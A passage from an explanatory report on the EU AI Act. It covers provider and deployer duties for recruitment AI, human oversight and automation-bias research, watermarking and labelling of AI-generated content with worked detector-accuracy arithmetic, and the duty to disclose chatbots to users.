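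| The terms of service ban recruitment, but the advertising shows it | The chatbot's maker |
| The maker rules out recruitment clearly in every document | The employer, for changing the purpose |
| A software firm built a ranking tool on another company's model | The software firm |

MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI bans all but a few valuable clients from using ChatGPT to screen CVs. It remains unclear whether all of ChatGPT would then be high-risk or only the version those clients use.

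Under Article 25, an employer that changes a chatbot's purpose so that it becomes a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, which include documenting the system and assessing whether it conforms to the law. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help by supplying technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer could be responsible for the accuracy of a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

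Treating the employer as the provider seems fair to the chatbot's maker, which may never have tested it on job applications. It also gives an employer with good legal advice a good reason to buy a tool designed for recruitment. A manager at a small firm who pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot probably does not know that the law might make the firm a provider, and the applicants will not know either.

### Instructions, oversight and accuracy

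Providers of high-risk systems must meet several requirements before selling them, three of which directly affect whether people can judge the output. For recruitment tools, the provider checks its own compliance.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to come with clear instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. A ranking tool's instructions might say that it works less well on CVs translated from another language, which is much more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

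However, the instructions are for deployers. This works fairly well in recruitment, because the employer is the deployer and can share the instructions with the staff who read the rankings. Applicants have no right to see them. Other parts of the Act require the employer to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and entitle anyone significantly affected by the resulting decision to an explanation of the system's role in it. An applicant might use that explanation to contest a rejection, but would receive it only after the harm had occurred.

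Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which a generative system particularly needs. For a hiring tool, there is no established correct answer to which of 200 applicants is best. A provider might measure how often the tool agrees with an employer's past decisions, but if those decisions favoured men, a tool that copied them would score well. Consistency is easier to test, because a provider can submit the same CVs in a different order or under different names and count how often the ranking changes.

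Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to have cybersecurity and robustness, meaning resilience to errors and inconsistencies. Of these two requirements, Article 55 applies only cybersecurity to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which may underlie high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both sets of provisions.

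Article 14 addresses user trust most directly. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

The AI Act is one of the few binding laws that mention automation bias, but people can be aware of the bias without resisting it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the awareness duty falls on providers, while some causes of the bias lie in the context in which people use the system. For example, a software firm can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how long a recruiter has to review each application. The Act also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence,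 training and authority, which helps, but it does not limit their workload. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty about awareness. An inspector can confirm that a warning exists, but would need an experiment to learn whether it changes anyone's decisions.

Article 14 also mentions overreliance but not underreliance. It provides for people to override a system's recommendations, and a recruiter can use that power to dismiss good ones out of prejudice. Its one firm procedural rule requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The article does not require a similar second check for decisions about job applicants.

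### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties on recruitment tools applies yet. They would have started on August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier, on July 27. Article 113 now sets these dates:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of their purpose (Annex III), such as recruitment tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
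| High-risk because they are part of a regulated product (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These let companies plan, but the standards could again not be ready when the rules are due to start.

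The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August. By then they had published one standard, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company works.

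The standards that would spell out what Articles 13 to 15 require were still in development. They include prEN 18229, a planned two-part framework for AI trustworthiness. One part covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other covers accuracy and robustness. Until such standards exist, each provider must decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate and justify that decision if an authority asks. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It refers companies to the Code of Practice, which, unlike harmonised standards, does not carry a legal presumption of compliance.

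### Whether overseers catch bad recommendations

Article 14 rests on the assumption that a competent person can notice when a system goes wrong. The Commission's research centre tested this assumption in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

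The professionals were equally likely to follow both systems, so their trust was not calibrated to the systems' fairness. Their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality. As with Ann, who accepts every answer, improving the system helped people who could not tell that it had improved. EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the research, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

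Professionals can hardly be blamed for missing this kind of bias, because it is almost invisible in single cases. Suppose a tool recommends 30 of every 100 qualified men and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. To correct this, a recruiter would have to accept six of the 76 rejected women, but nothing in any one file shows which six. Even if she looked at the totals, she would need several hundred applicants of each sex to distinguish the gap from chance. The provider, with thousands of test cases, can find it far more easily, so the group-by-group results in Article 13 are more promising than relying on recruiters to notice the bias.

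People also follow AI recommendations when the bias is much less subtle. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen CVs with simulated AI systems that favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations before screening made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. This is some evidence that the kind of awareness Article 14 aims for can help, but the effect is small compared with the influence of the biased systems.

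Overseers also have trouble with ordinary errors. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft Act, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect output. He argues that the law should rely on human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Article 14 does address automation bias, so his complaint that the Act ignores human error in supervision goes too far. But the Act does not require the evidence he wants, and a provider can describe its oversight measures without showing that they work.

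The best evidence on the other side comes from a child welfare hotline in the United States, where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view of each case.

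This difference may explain much of the disagreement. A person with independent information can catch a score that doesn't match an applicant's file, but she has little chance of catching a small bias spread over hundreds of files. Generative systems may make even the mismatched score harder to catch. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise and rank 200 CVs, and reads only the summaries, her information about the applicants comes from the system she is supposed to oversee. An invented qualification in a summary would seem to justify the ranking. The Act would do more for calibration if providers had to plant known errors in a trial and report how many of them overseers caught.

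### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), which first appeared while the law was a draft, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The EU wants people to trust AI so that they will adopt it, but the Act sorts systems by risk and treats a system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, they concluded that this picture of trust is too simple. They doubt that the EU can engineer citizens' trust in this way, and warn that people's actual trust may not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use.

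Article 9 of the final EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until those that remain are acceptable, but it does not specify who must find them acceptable. For example, an employer may accept a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one in fifty good applicants because it saves weeks of work, but the rejected applicants gain nothing from it.

People who use generative AI have to judge each answer, because even a system that complies with the Act will sometimes confabulate. This weakens one possible defence of the Act, which is that a safety law does not need to produce trust. Food hygiene rules make restaurants safer whatever diners think of them, and the Commission's statement that Europeans "can trust" AI may mean only that they would be right to. The defence works for products that are nearly always safe, since a diner does not have to judge each mouthful.

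Another reply is that the Act requires more than acceptable risk. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Andrea Ferrario describes a trustworthy system as one that keeps a set of documented commitments suited to its purpose, such as commitments on accuracy, fairness and transparency. He finds this approach widely endorsed in AI regulation. Articles 13 and 15 fit his description quite well, because a declared accuracy level is a commitment that can be checked and can vary by degree. The conflation charge is therefore weaker against those two articles than against the Act's risk classification or Article 9.

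Still, the provider writes most of the commitments, and its documents may not stay accurate for long. Ferrario imagines a hospital whose triage system the provider retrains overnight for about a month. Overall accuracy stays the same, but the explanations become useless, and some doctors stop trusting the system. The provider insists that it is the same product. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Ferrario also recommends standardised, auditable reports on trustworthiness so that others can compare a system over time. Such reports would be valuable for generative systems because companies update them often.

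Any standard of trustworthiness needs a threshold, so the law has to decide what risk is acceptable. But the risk treated as acceptable can rise without a model becoming more trustworthy. At the July 2026 meeting on the Code, participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company could consider releasing a riskier model because its competitors had already released unsafe ones. The AI Office said that companies could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A company that invoked one would be accepting more risk even though its model had become no more reliable, and users would have no reason to trust the model more.

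## EU rules on marking and labelling AI-generated content

The EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but the Act's transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026. Article 50(2) requires AI-generated content to be marked, which means embedding a machine-readable signal in it. Article 50(4) requires deepfakes and some published text to be labelled with a notice that people can see or hear. Both rules concern where content came from, so a confabulated answer gets the same mark as a correct one.

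### Who has to mark and who has to label

Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output and give people a way to detect the mark. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.

Deployers must label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can be a deepfake. Deployers must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds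 editorial responsibility for it.

Most of the examples below come from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding.

| Content | Mark by the provider | Label by the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot corrects the grammar of a letter or translates it | Not required | Not required |
| A chatbot writes computer code | Not required | Not required |
| A chatbot summarises the news for one user | Required | Not required, because nobody publishes it |
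| A newspaper's website posts an unchecked AI summary of a council decision | Required | Required |
| An editor checks the same summary and the newspaper takes responsibility | Required | Not required |
| An advertiser's AI image makes a product look better than it is | Required | Required |
| An AI image shows a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Required | Not required |
| A film uses AI to make a real actor look younger | Required on the final version | Required, but in a way that does not spoil the film |

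For the text exemption to apply, the Commission expects someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If anyone then uses AI to make substantive changes, the exemption lapses.

Because of this exemption, a label on text can reveal more than a label on an image. If publishers labelled only what the law requires, an AI label on a news article would show that nobody had taken responsibility for checking it, a good reason to trust it less. A label on a deepfake shows only how it was made, and the deepfake may accurately reconstruct a real event. However, publishers can also label articles that an editor has checked, and readers cannot tell these from the unchecked ones.

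The labelling duty has large gaps. It does not cover purely personal activity, so someone who fakes a video of a politician to amuse his friends does not have to label it under Article 50. It also does not cover online platforms that only host other people's content, because they are not deployers. The Commission strongly encourages these platforms to preserve marks, and a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

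Authorities can fine a company that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to start marking. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this extra time has now run out. The extension never applied to labelling. Nobody has to go back and label a deepfake made before August 2, but older AI text needs a label if someone publishes it after that date.

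### The Code of Practice

These duties have a separate code of practice from the one for general-purpose models. The first section of *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is for providers, and the second is for deployers. The six independent experts published it on June 10, after three rounds of consultation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*, the Commission issued a favourable opinion on July 8, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate a day later.

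Companies that do not sign the Code should compare their own methods with its measures and expect more requests for information. But Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) warns clients that signing the Code is not a safe harbour, since national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does in practice.

By November 18, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. The list did not include xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Apple or Adobe, which must still obey the law if they offer generative systems in the EU. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, small marketing agencies and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites.

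The Code generally requires two layers of marking, because no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements. One is digitally signed metadata, a record stored in the file. The other is an imperceptible watermark, a pattern in the content itself. A PDF or Word document can hold both. Plain text, such as a reply in a chat window, cannot hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which a language model writes.)

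Companies must also provide detectors, usually free of charge, and must make them available to the general public if the public may see the content. Plain text is again the exception, because text watermarks are less reliable. Companies may temporarily limit text detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, so an ordinary reader may have no way to check an article for a watermark.

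Each company's watermark generally needs its own detector. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared checking service or a "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

The Code requires companies to measure how often their detectors make mistakes but sets no maximum error rate. It considers a detector effective if people can access and understand its results. Companies may test this with user panels but do not have to.

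Labels must include the letters "AI" and appear by the time a person first sees the content. Deployers can design their own or use one of three free EU icons: a basic "AI" icon, one with the word "generated" and one with the word "modified". An audio-only deepfake starts with a short spoken notice. In user tests in several member states, the icons with an added word were easier to notice and understand. The tests also covered trust and perceived authenticity, but the published summary does not report whether seeing an icon made people better at telling true content from false. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that labels are meant to inform people about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

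### How signed metadata works and fails

The most widely used format for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a system generates an image, its software writes a statement of origin and computes a short code, called a hash, from the image data. It then signs both with the AI company's secret key. A checking program recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the company's public certificate. The check fails if someone has altered the image or the statement.

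Such a record is hard to forge but easy to remove. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploading, resizing, converting the file and taking a screenshot among the ways it can disappear. People do most of these things every day without wanting to deceive anyone.

An image watermark handles this problem better. The software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a detector looks for the pattern. The watermark can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing may destroy it, and it holds much less information than metadata.

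### How a text watermark works and fails

A language model often has several plausible choices for the next token. *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (Campus Technology, 2026) explains that the watermark influences those choices without changing the text's meaning.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple text watermark. Before generating each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. Commercial systems may differ in the details.

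Suppose the lists are the same size, so ordinary text is about 50% green, and the watermark raises this to 65%. The table shows how often unmarked text would have at least that many green tokens by chance.

| Passage | Green tokens expected with the watermark | Unmarked passages that reach this number |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 130 | Fewer than 1 in 50,000 |
| 200 tokens, half of them rewritten by a person | 115 | About 1 in 50 |
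| 40 tokens | 26 | About 1 in 25 |

A detector can classify the first passage with near certainty, but for the other two it would have to miss many watermarks or wrongly flag many human-written texts. Uuk reports that the 200-token threshold, roughly 150 words, is a compromise that the Code's drafters discussed with the main providers. Watermarking also requires more than one acceptable next token, which a model doesn't have when it quotes a law or gives a phone number. A bank chatbot's one-sentence reply about the cost of a transfer will probably have no usable watermark.

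After Anthropic announced its watermark, critics argued that interfering with word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, one of the Code's chairs, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The best public evidence supports her. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared user ratings for nearly 20 million replies from the Gemini chatbot, some watermarked and some not, and found no significant difference.

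Forgery is a less familiar problem. To discredit a genuine letter, someone could ask a chatbot to lightly rephrase it and then circulate the watermarked copy as proof that the letter was fake. The Code requires companies to assess how well their marks resist copying and tampering, but a detector cannot show why someone used a chatbot.

### What the companies do

Anthropic marks the output of models launched in the EU since August 2, and applies the marks worldwide. Text gets a watermark, and supported image files get C2PA metadata. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the detector may flag human-written text that Claude only proofread or translated, and may miss short or heavily rewritten text. Anthropic therefore claims only that marked content "may have been processed by Claude", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic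 starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*.

The Commission exempts proofreading and translation from marking because they do not create new content. Marking them anyway is honest, but it makes the mark less useful because readers cannot tell a novel proofread with AI from mass-produced AI articles that nobody read before publication.

OpenAI has attached metadata to images since 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID, Google's watermark, to images, and in July it extended the watermark to audio. It began marking text in October, but only in the EU. People can upload an image or audio file to OpenAI's public checker, which looks for both the metadata and the watermark. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, since the marks may have been lost. OpenAI also warns that a positive result does not confirm that an image is accurate or presented in the right context.

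Google names Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI among the partners for its SynthID watermark (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Sharing one watermark makes checking simpler, but a method for defeating it would then work on many companies' content. Meta announced its approach to labelling AI content on its platforms in February 2024. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) describes a research demo that helps people check whether Meta's AI made an image.

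### What a flag is worth

Suppose a reader runs a detector on 10,000 online items. AI made 10% of them, and half of the AI items have a mark. The detector catches 95% of the marks and wrongly flags 1% of the human-made items. For simplicity, this example assumes that it never flags an unmarked AI item.

- AI items flagged: 1,000 × 50% × 95% = 475
- human items flagged: 9,000 × 1% = 90
- chance that a flagged item is AI-made: 475 ÷ 565 = 84%
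- chance that an unflagged item is AI-made: 525 ÷ 9,435 = 5.6%

A flag is strong evidence here that an item is AI-made, although about one flagged item in six is human-made. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that an item is human-made, since it only lowers the chance that the item is AI-made from 10% to 5.6%.

Both figures improve as marking spreads:

| Share of AI items with a mark | Flagged items that are AI-made | Unflagged items that are AI-made |
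|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 9.2% |
| 25% | 73% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 84% | 5.6% |
| 75% | 89% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 91% | 0.6% |

When marking is rare, a flag is right only slightly more than half the time, because false alarms are about as common as correct flags. The first figure then levels off at 91%, since wider marking doesn't reduce the 90 human items that the detector wrongly flags, and only a better detector can. The second figure keeps falling, so most of the benefit of going from 50% to 100% marking is that the absence of a flag becomes more informative.

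The results also depend on the other assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one of them and keeps the share of AI items with a mark at half.

| Change | Flagged items that are AI-made | Unflagged items that are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 5.6% |
| The detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of human items | 98% | 5.5% |
| The detector also flags the 5% of human items that a chatbot proofread | 47% | 5.8% |
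| The reader runs ten companies' detectors, each with its own 1% of false alarms | 36% | 6.1% |
| AI makes half of all items | 98% | 35% |

The proofreading row shows how much Anthropic's first limit could matter. If only one human writer in twenty has used a chatbot to tidy up a text, most flagged texts could be human work. The row for ten detectors gives a good reason for the Code's deadline on interoperability, because someone who doesn't know which company's system might have made an item has to try every detector, and the false alarms add up. A signpost to the right detector would avoid most of them.

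The last row may already describe parts of the internet. Where AI makes half of the content, an item with a clean result still has about a one-in-three chance of being AI-made.

These calculations assume that marks go missing at random, but people who want to deceive will remove them on purpose or use a system that adds none. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 AI items are deliberate fakes and none has a mark. When half of all AI items have a mark, the fakes make up 100 of the 9,435 unflagged items, or 1.1%. If every honest AI user then adopts marking, the fakes make up 100 of 9,055, which is still 1.1%. The unflagged items now contain far less AI content, but a reader is just as likely to meet a fake among them, and she is worse off if she has become less careful when the detector finds nothing.

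Marking still helps against careless deception. Many people who pass on a false image did not make it and would not think to strip a watermark. A newspaper can run a photograph through a detector before printing it, and platforms can use the marks to add visible labels automatically.

### Whether labels improve judgement

A label helps readers judge truth if it lowers their belief in false content more than in true content. Suppose people believe 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. If a label lowers both figures by five percentage points, people are more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. In the terms used for Ann and Ben, overreliance falls but underreliance rises.

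The largest of the experiments here on AI images found that labels reduce belief. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans in two studies. Some labels explained how someone had made the image, while others warned that it could mislead. Every label lowered belief in the claim that went with the image. Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. (Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that engagement drops considerably once people know that AI made something, so this may depend on the setting.)

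All the images in those studies were misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. The studies cannot show how the same labels would affect belief in true content.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of labelling headlines as AI-generated on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. They published the results in 2024, well before the EU's rules applied, as *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

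Altay and Gilardi traced the suspicion to an assumption that AI had fully written the labelled headlines without human supervision. That assumption would often be right under Article 50(4), which requires a label on text only when nobody has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. European readers could therefore be justified in trusting labelled news less, if unreviewed AI articles contain more errors and publishers do not label everything to be safe. The EU icons distinguish "generated" from "modified" content but do not show whether a person has checked it.

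Labels seem to have much less effect on how people respond to arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

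This need not conflict with the findings on images. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and it loses most of its force if it was AI-generated. The quality of an argument about student athletes depends on its reasons, whoever wrote it, so ignoring the label may be sensible. Ignoring it is less sensible when the argument rests on facts the reader cannot check, because a model may have confabulated them. Headlines fall between the two, which fits the modest effect Altay and Gilardi found. If this explanation is right, Article 50(4) should do more against fake photographs than against mass-produced political persuasion.

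### Who pays for honesty

Labels also affect trust in the people who use them. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) found that people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than people who did not mention it. In one experiment, students' trust in a professor was about 16% lower when the professor admitted using AI for grading. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove the effect. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who liked technology.

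A company that labels its AI-generated content may therefore lose trust to a competitor that uses the same AI without disclosing it. This is a good reason to require labelling by law, but the law only removes the disadvantage if the competitor runs a real risk of getting caught. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI, so reliable detectors would make disclosure the safer choice. A publisher that breaks the rule is less likely to be caught if the content is text, because detectors are weakest for text and companies can restrict access to them.

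### Trust in content without a label

Labels on some items can change how people see the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, demonstrated this with fact-checking warnings. In a study of 5,271 people, those who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than did those who saw no warnings at all. They apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline.

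*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels on AI images made people less likely to believe the false claims that accompanied them, as lawmakers would hope, but also less likely to believe true ones. Where labels were in use, people also found false claims more credible when a real photograph accompanied them.

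The last finding is the most worrying for the EU's approach, because misleading people does not require AI. An old photograph of a flood with a new date on it has no AI-generated content to mark or label. A reader who has learned to look for the "AI" icon may be reassured by its absence, even though the absence has no bearing on whether the caption is true. The reader may also be reassured by an AI fake whose maker removed the watermark, and the arithmetic above suggests that wider marking would not make such fakes rarer among unflagged items.

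None of these experiments tested the EU icons on people who had seen them regularly for months. With longer exposure, readers might learn what a missing label means, or they might stop noticing labels. The Code encourages companies to teach people how to interpret detection results, which could help if companies also explain that a negative result proves little.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that adding a "true" tag to some of the verified headlines eliminated the extra belief in untagged false headlines, presumably because a missing tag no longer looked like approval. C2PA metadata could work similarly for images, since it can also record that a photograph came from a particular camera. Some camera makers already offer this, but Article 50 does not require it. If such records became common, an image without one would look unverified instead of genuine, although a signed photograph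 of a real flood could still appear under the wrong date.

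## The EU duty to tell people they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. This duty is separate from the rules on marking and labeling content that AI has produced. It took effect on August 2, 2026, with no extra time for systems already on the market.

In its guidelines of July 20, 2026, the European Commission cites the AI Act's preamble to explain that notifying people they are talking to an AI should help them make informed decisions about its output, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Few rules on AI have a purpose so close to calibrated trust. But the notice only has to make clear that the other party is not human.

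### Which conversations need a notice

Article 50(1) covers AI systems that providers intend to interact directly with people. Interaction means a two-way exchange. One question and one reply are enough, and the system may start the exchange. Customers need no notice when a support worker uses AI suggestions to answer them, because they are still dealing with a person. However, a company cannot avoid the duty just because a human could have reviewed the AI's replies.

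The duty has two exceptions, one for interactions that are obviously with an AI and one for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. Most of these examples come from the guidelines.

| System | Notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional out-of-office email | No | It is not AI |
| Spam filter | No | It does not hold an exchange with anyone |
| Helpdesk chatbot on a website | Yes | Customers may think a person is replying |
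| Coding assistant sold only to professional developers | No | They can easily tell that it is AI |
| Character in a single-player video game | No | Nobody else could be playing |
| Robot pet that closely resembles a real animal | Yes | Its nature may be unclear |
| Undercover police chatbot authorised by law | No | It serves to investigate crime |
| Police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public | Yes | The police exception does not cover it |

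The provider judges whether it is obvious that people are talking to an AI from the viewpoint of an average member of the audience who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The audience includes everyone who might foreseeably use the system. If the general public can use it, the audience includes children, older people and people with disabilities, and in the Commission's view the provider then cannot rely on the exception for obvious interactions. The Commission argues that people may know chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one.

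The exception therefore mostly benefits companies whose users are trained professionals. A doctor who uses a diagnostic assistant knows that it is AI and needs no notice, but she can still defer to it too much.

### What counts as a notice

Article 50(5) sets the form and timing. People must get the information clearly and distinguishably, no later than their first interaction, and in line with accessibility law. The Commission expects a notice at least once at the start of a session. It does not prescribe any wording, but it considers several common notices insufficient on their own:

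- a sentence in the terms and conditions, which users often do not read
- a watermark or metadata, which users cannot see
- a vague word such as "assistant", which could describe a person
- a general statement that a website's services use AI, which does not identify the system in question
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs", which many people would not understand

In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, adds "I am a digital assistant" to the list of inadequate notices. AKOS also recommends repeating the notice several times during use. The Commission thinks a single prominent notice will usually be enough, and warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often.

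The Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings. These include conversations with children or other vulnerable people, complaints handling, companion apps, and advice on health, money or law. Some US states have their own rules on reminders for companion apps. If children may use a system, the notice must be easy for them to understand. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests they are confused about it.

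### A chatbot app, a voice agent and an email agent

Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot app with "AI" in its name. Most users will know they are talking to an AI, but the company still has to provide a notice because anyone can download the app. A line next to the text box would be enough. Since people will ask about symptoms and debts, the company may also need to remind them, either by repeating the notice when such topics come up or by keeping a label on the screen. If it charges a subscription, consumer law may separately require it to disclose the AI before the customer pays, even if the AI is obvious.

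An electricity company's voice agent needs a spoken notice at the start of each call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone may help callers with poor eyesight but is not enough by itself. On long calls the agent may have to repeat the notice, particularly after an interruption or when its role changes, for example from taking a meter reading to handling a complaint. The supplier must build in the notice if the company bought a finished product, but if the company had the agent developed and runs it under its own name, the company is the provider and has the duty.

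The hardest case is an agent that emails strangers for its owner, such as one that writes to landlords for a woman looking for a flat. According to the Commission, the agent must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it acts for, perhaps with a label at the top of each email. The provider can't know in advance whom the agent will contact, so it must design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including someone who represents a company. The agent must also identify itself to its owner at key steps, such as when it asks her to authorise a booking. If she properly reviews and sends each email herself, the landlord is dealing with her and needs no notice. Messages between two agents are also exempt, as long as they are not meant to reach a person.

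William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the view that an agent must name its owner, as well as disclose that it is an AI, as a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50(1). The provision requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI, so a court might not accept this view. That would be a loss for the people an agent contacts, because the owner's name shows them whose interests it serves.

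National authorities enforce the duty, while the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including the best-known chatbot apps. National enforcement started unevenly. Four days after the duty took effect, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., found that Denmark had not yet appointed a supervisor. Even with a supervisor in place, someone who received a proper notice and then a wrong answer has no complaint under Article 50(1).

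### AI literacy and the ban on manipulation

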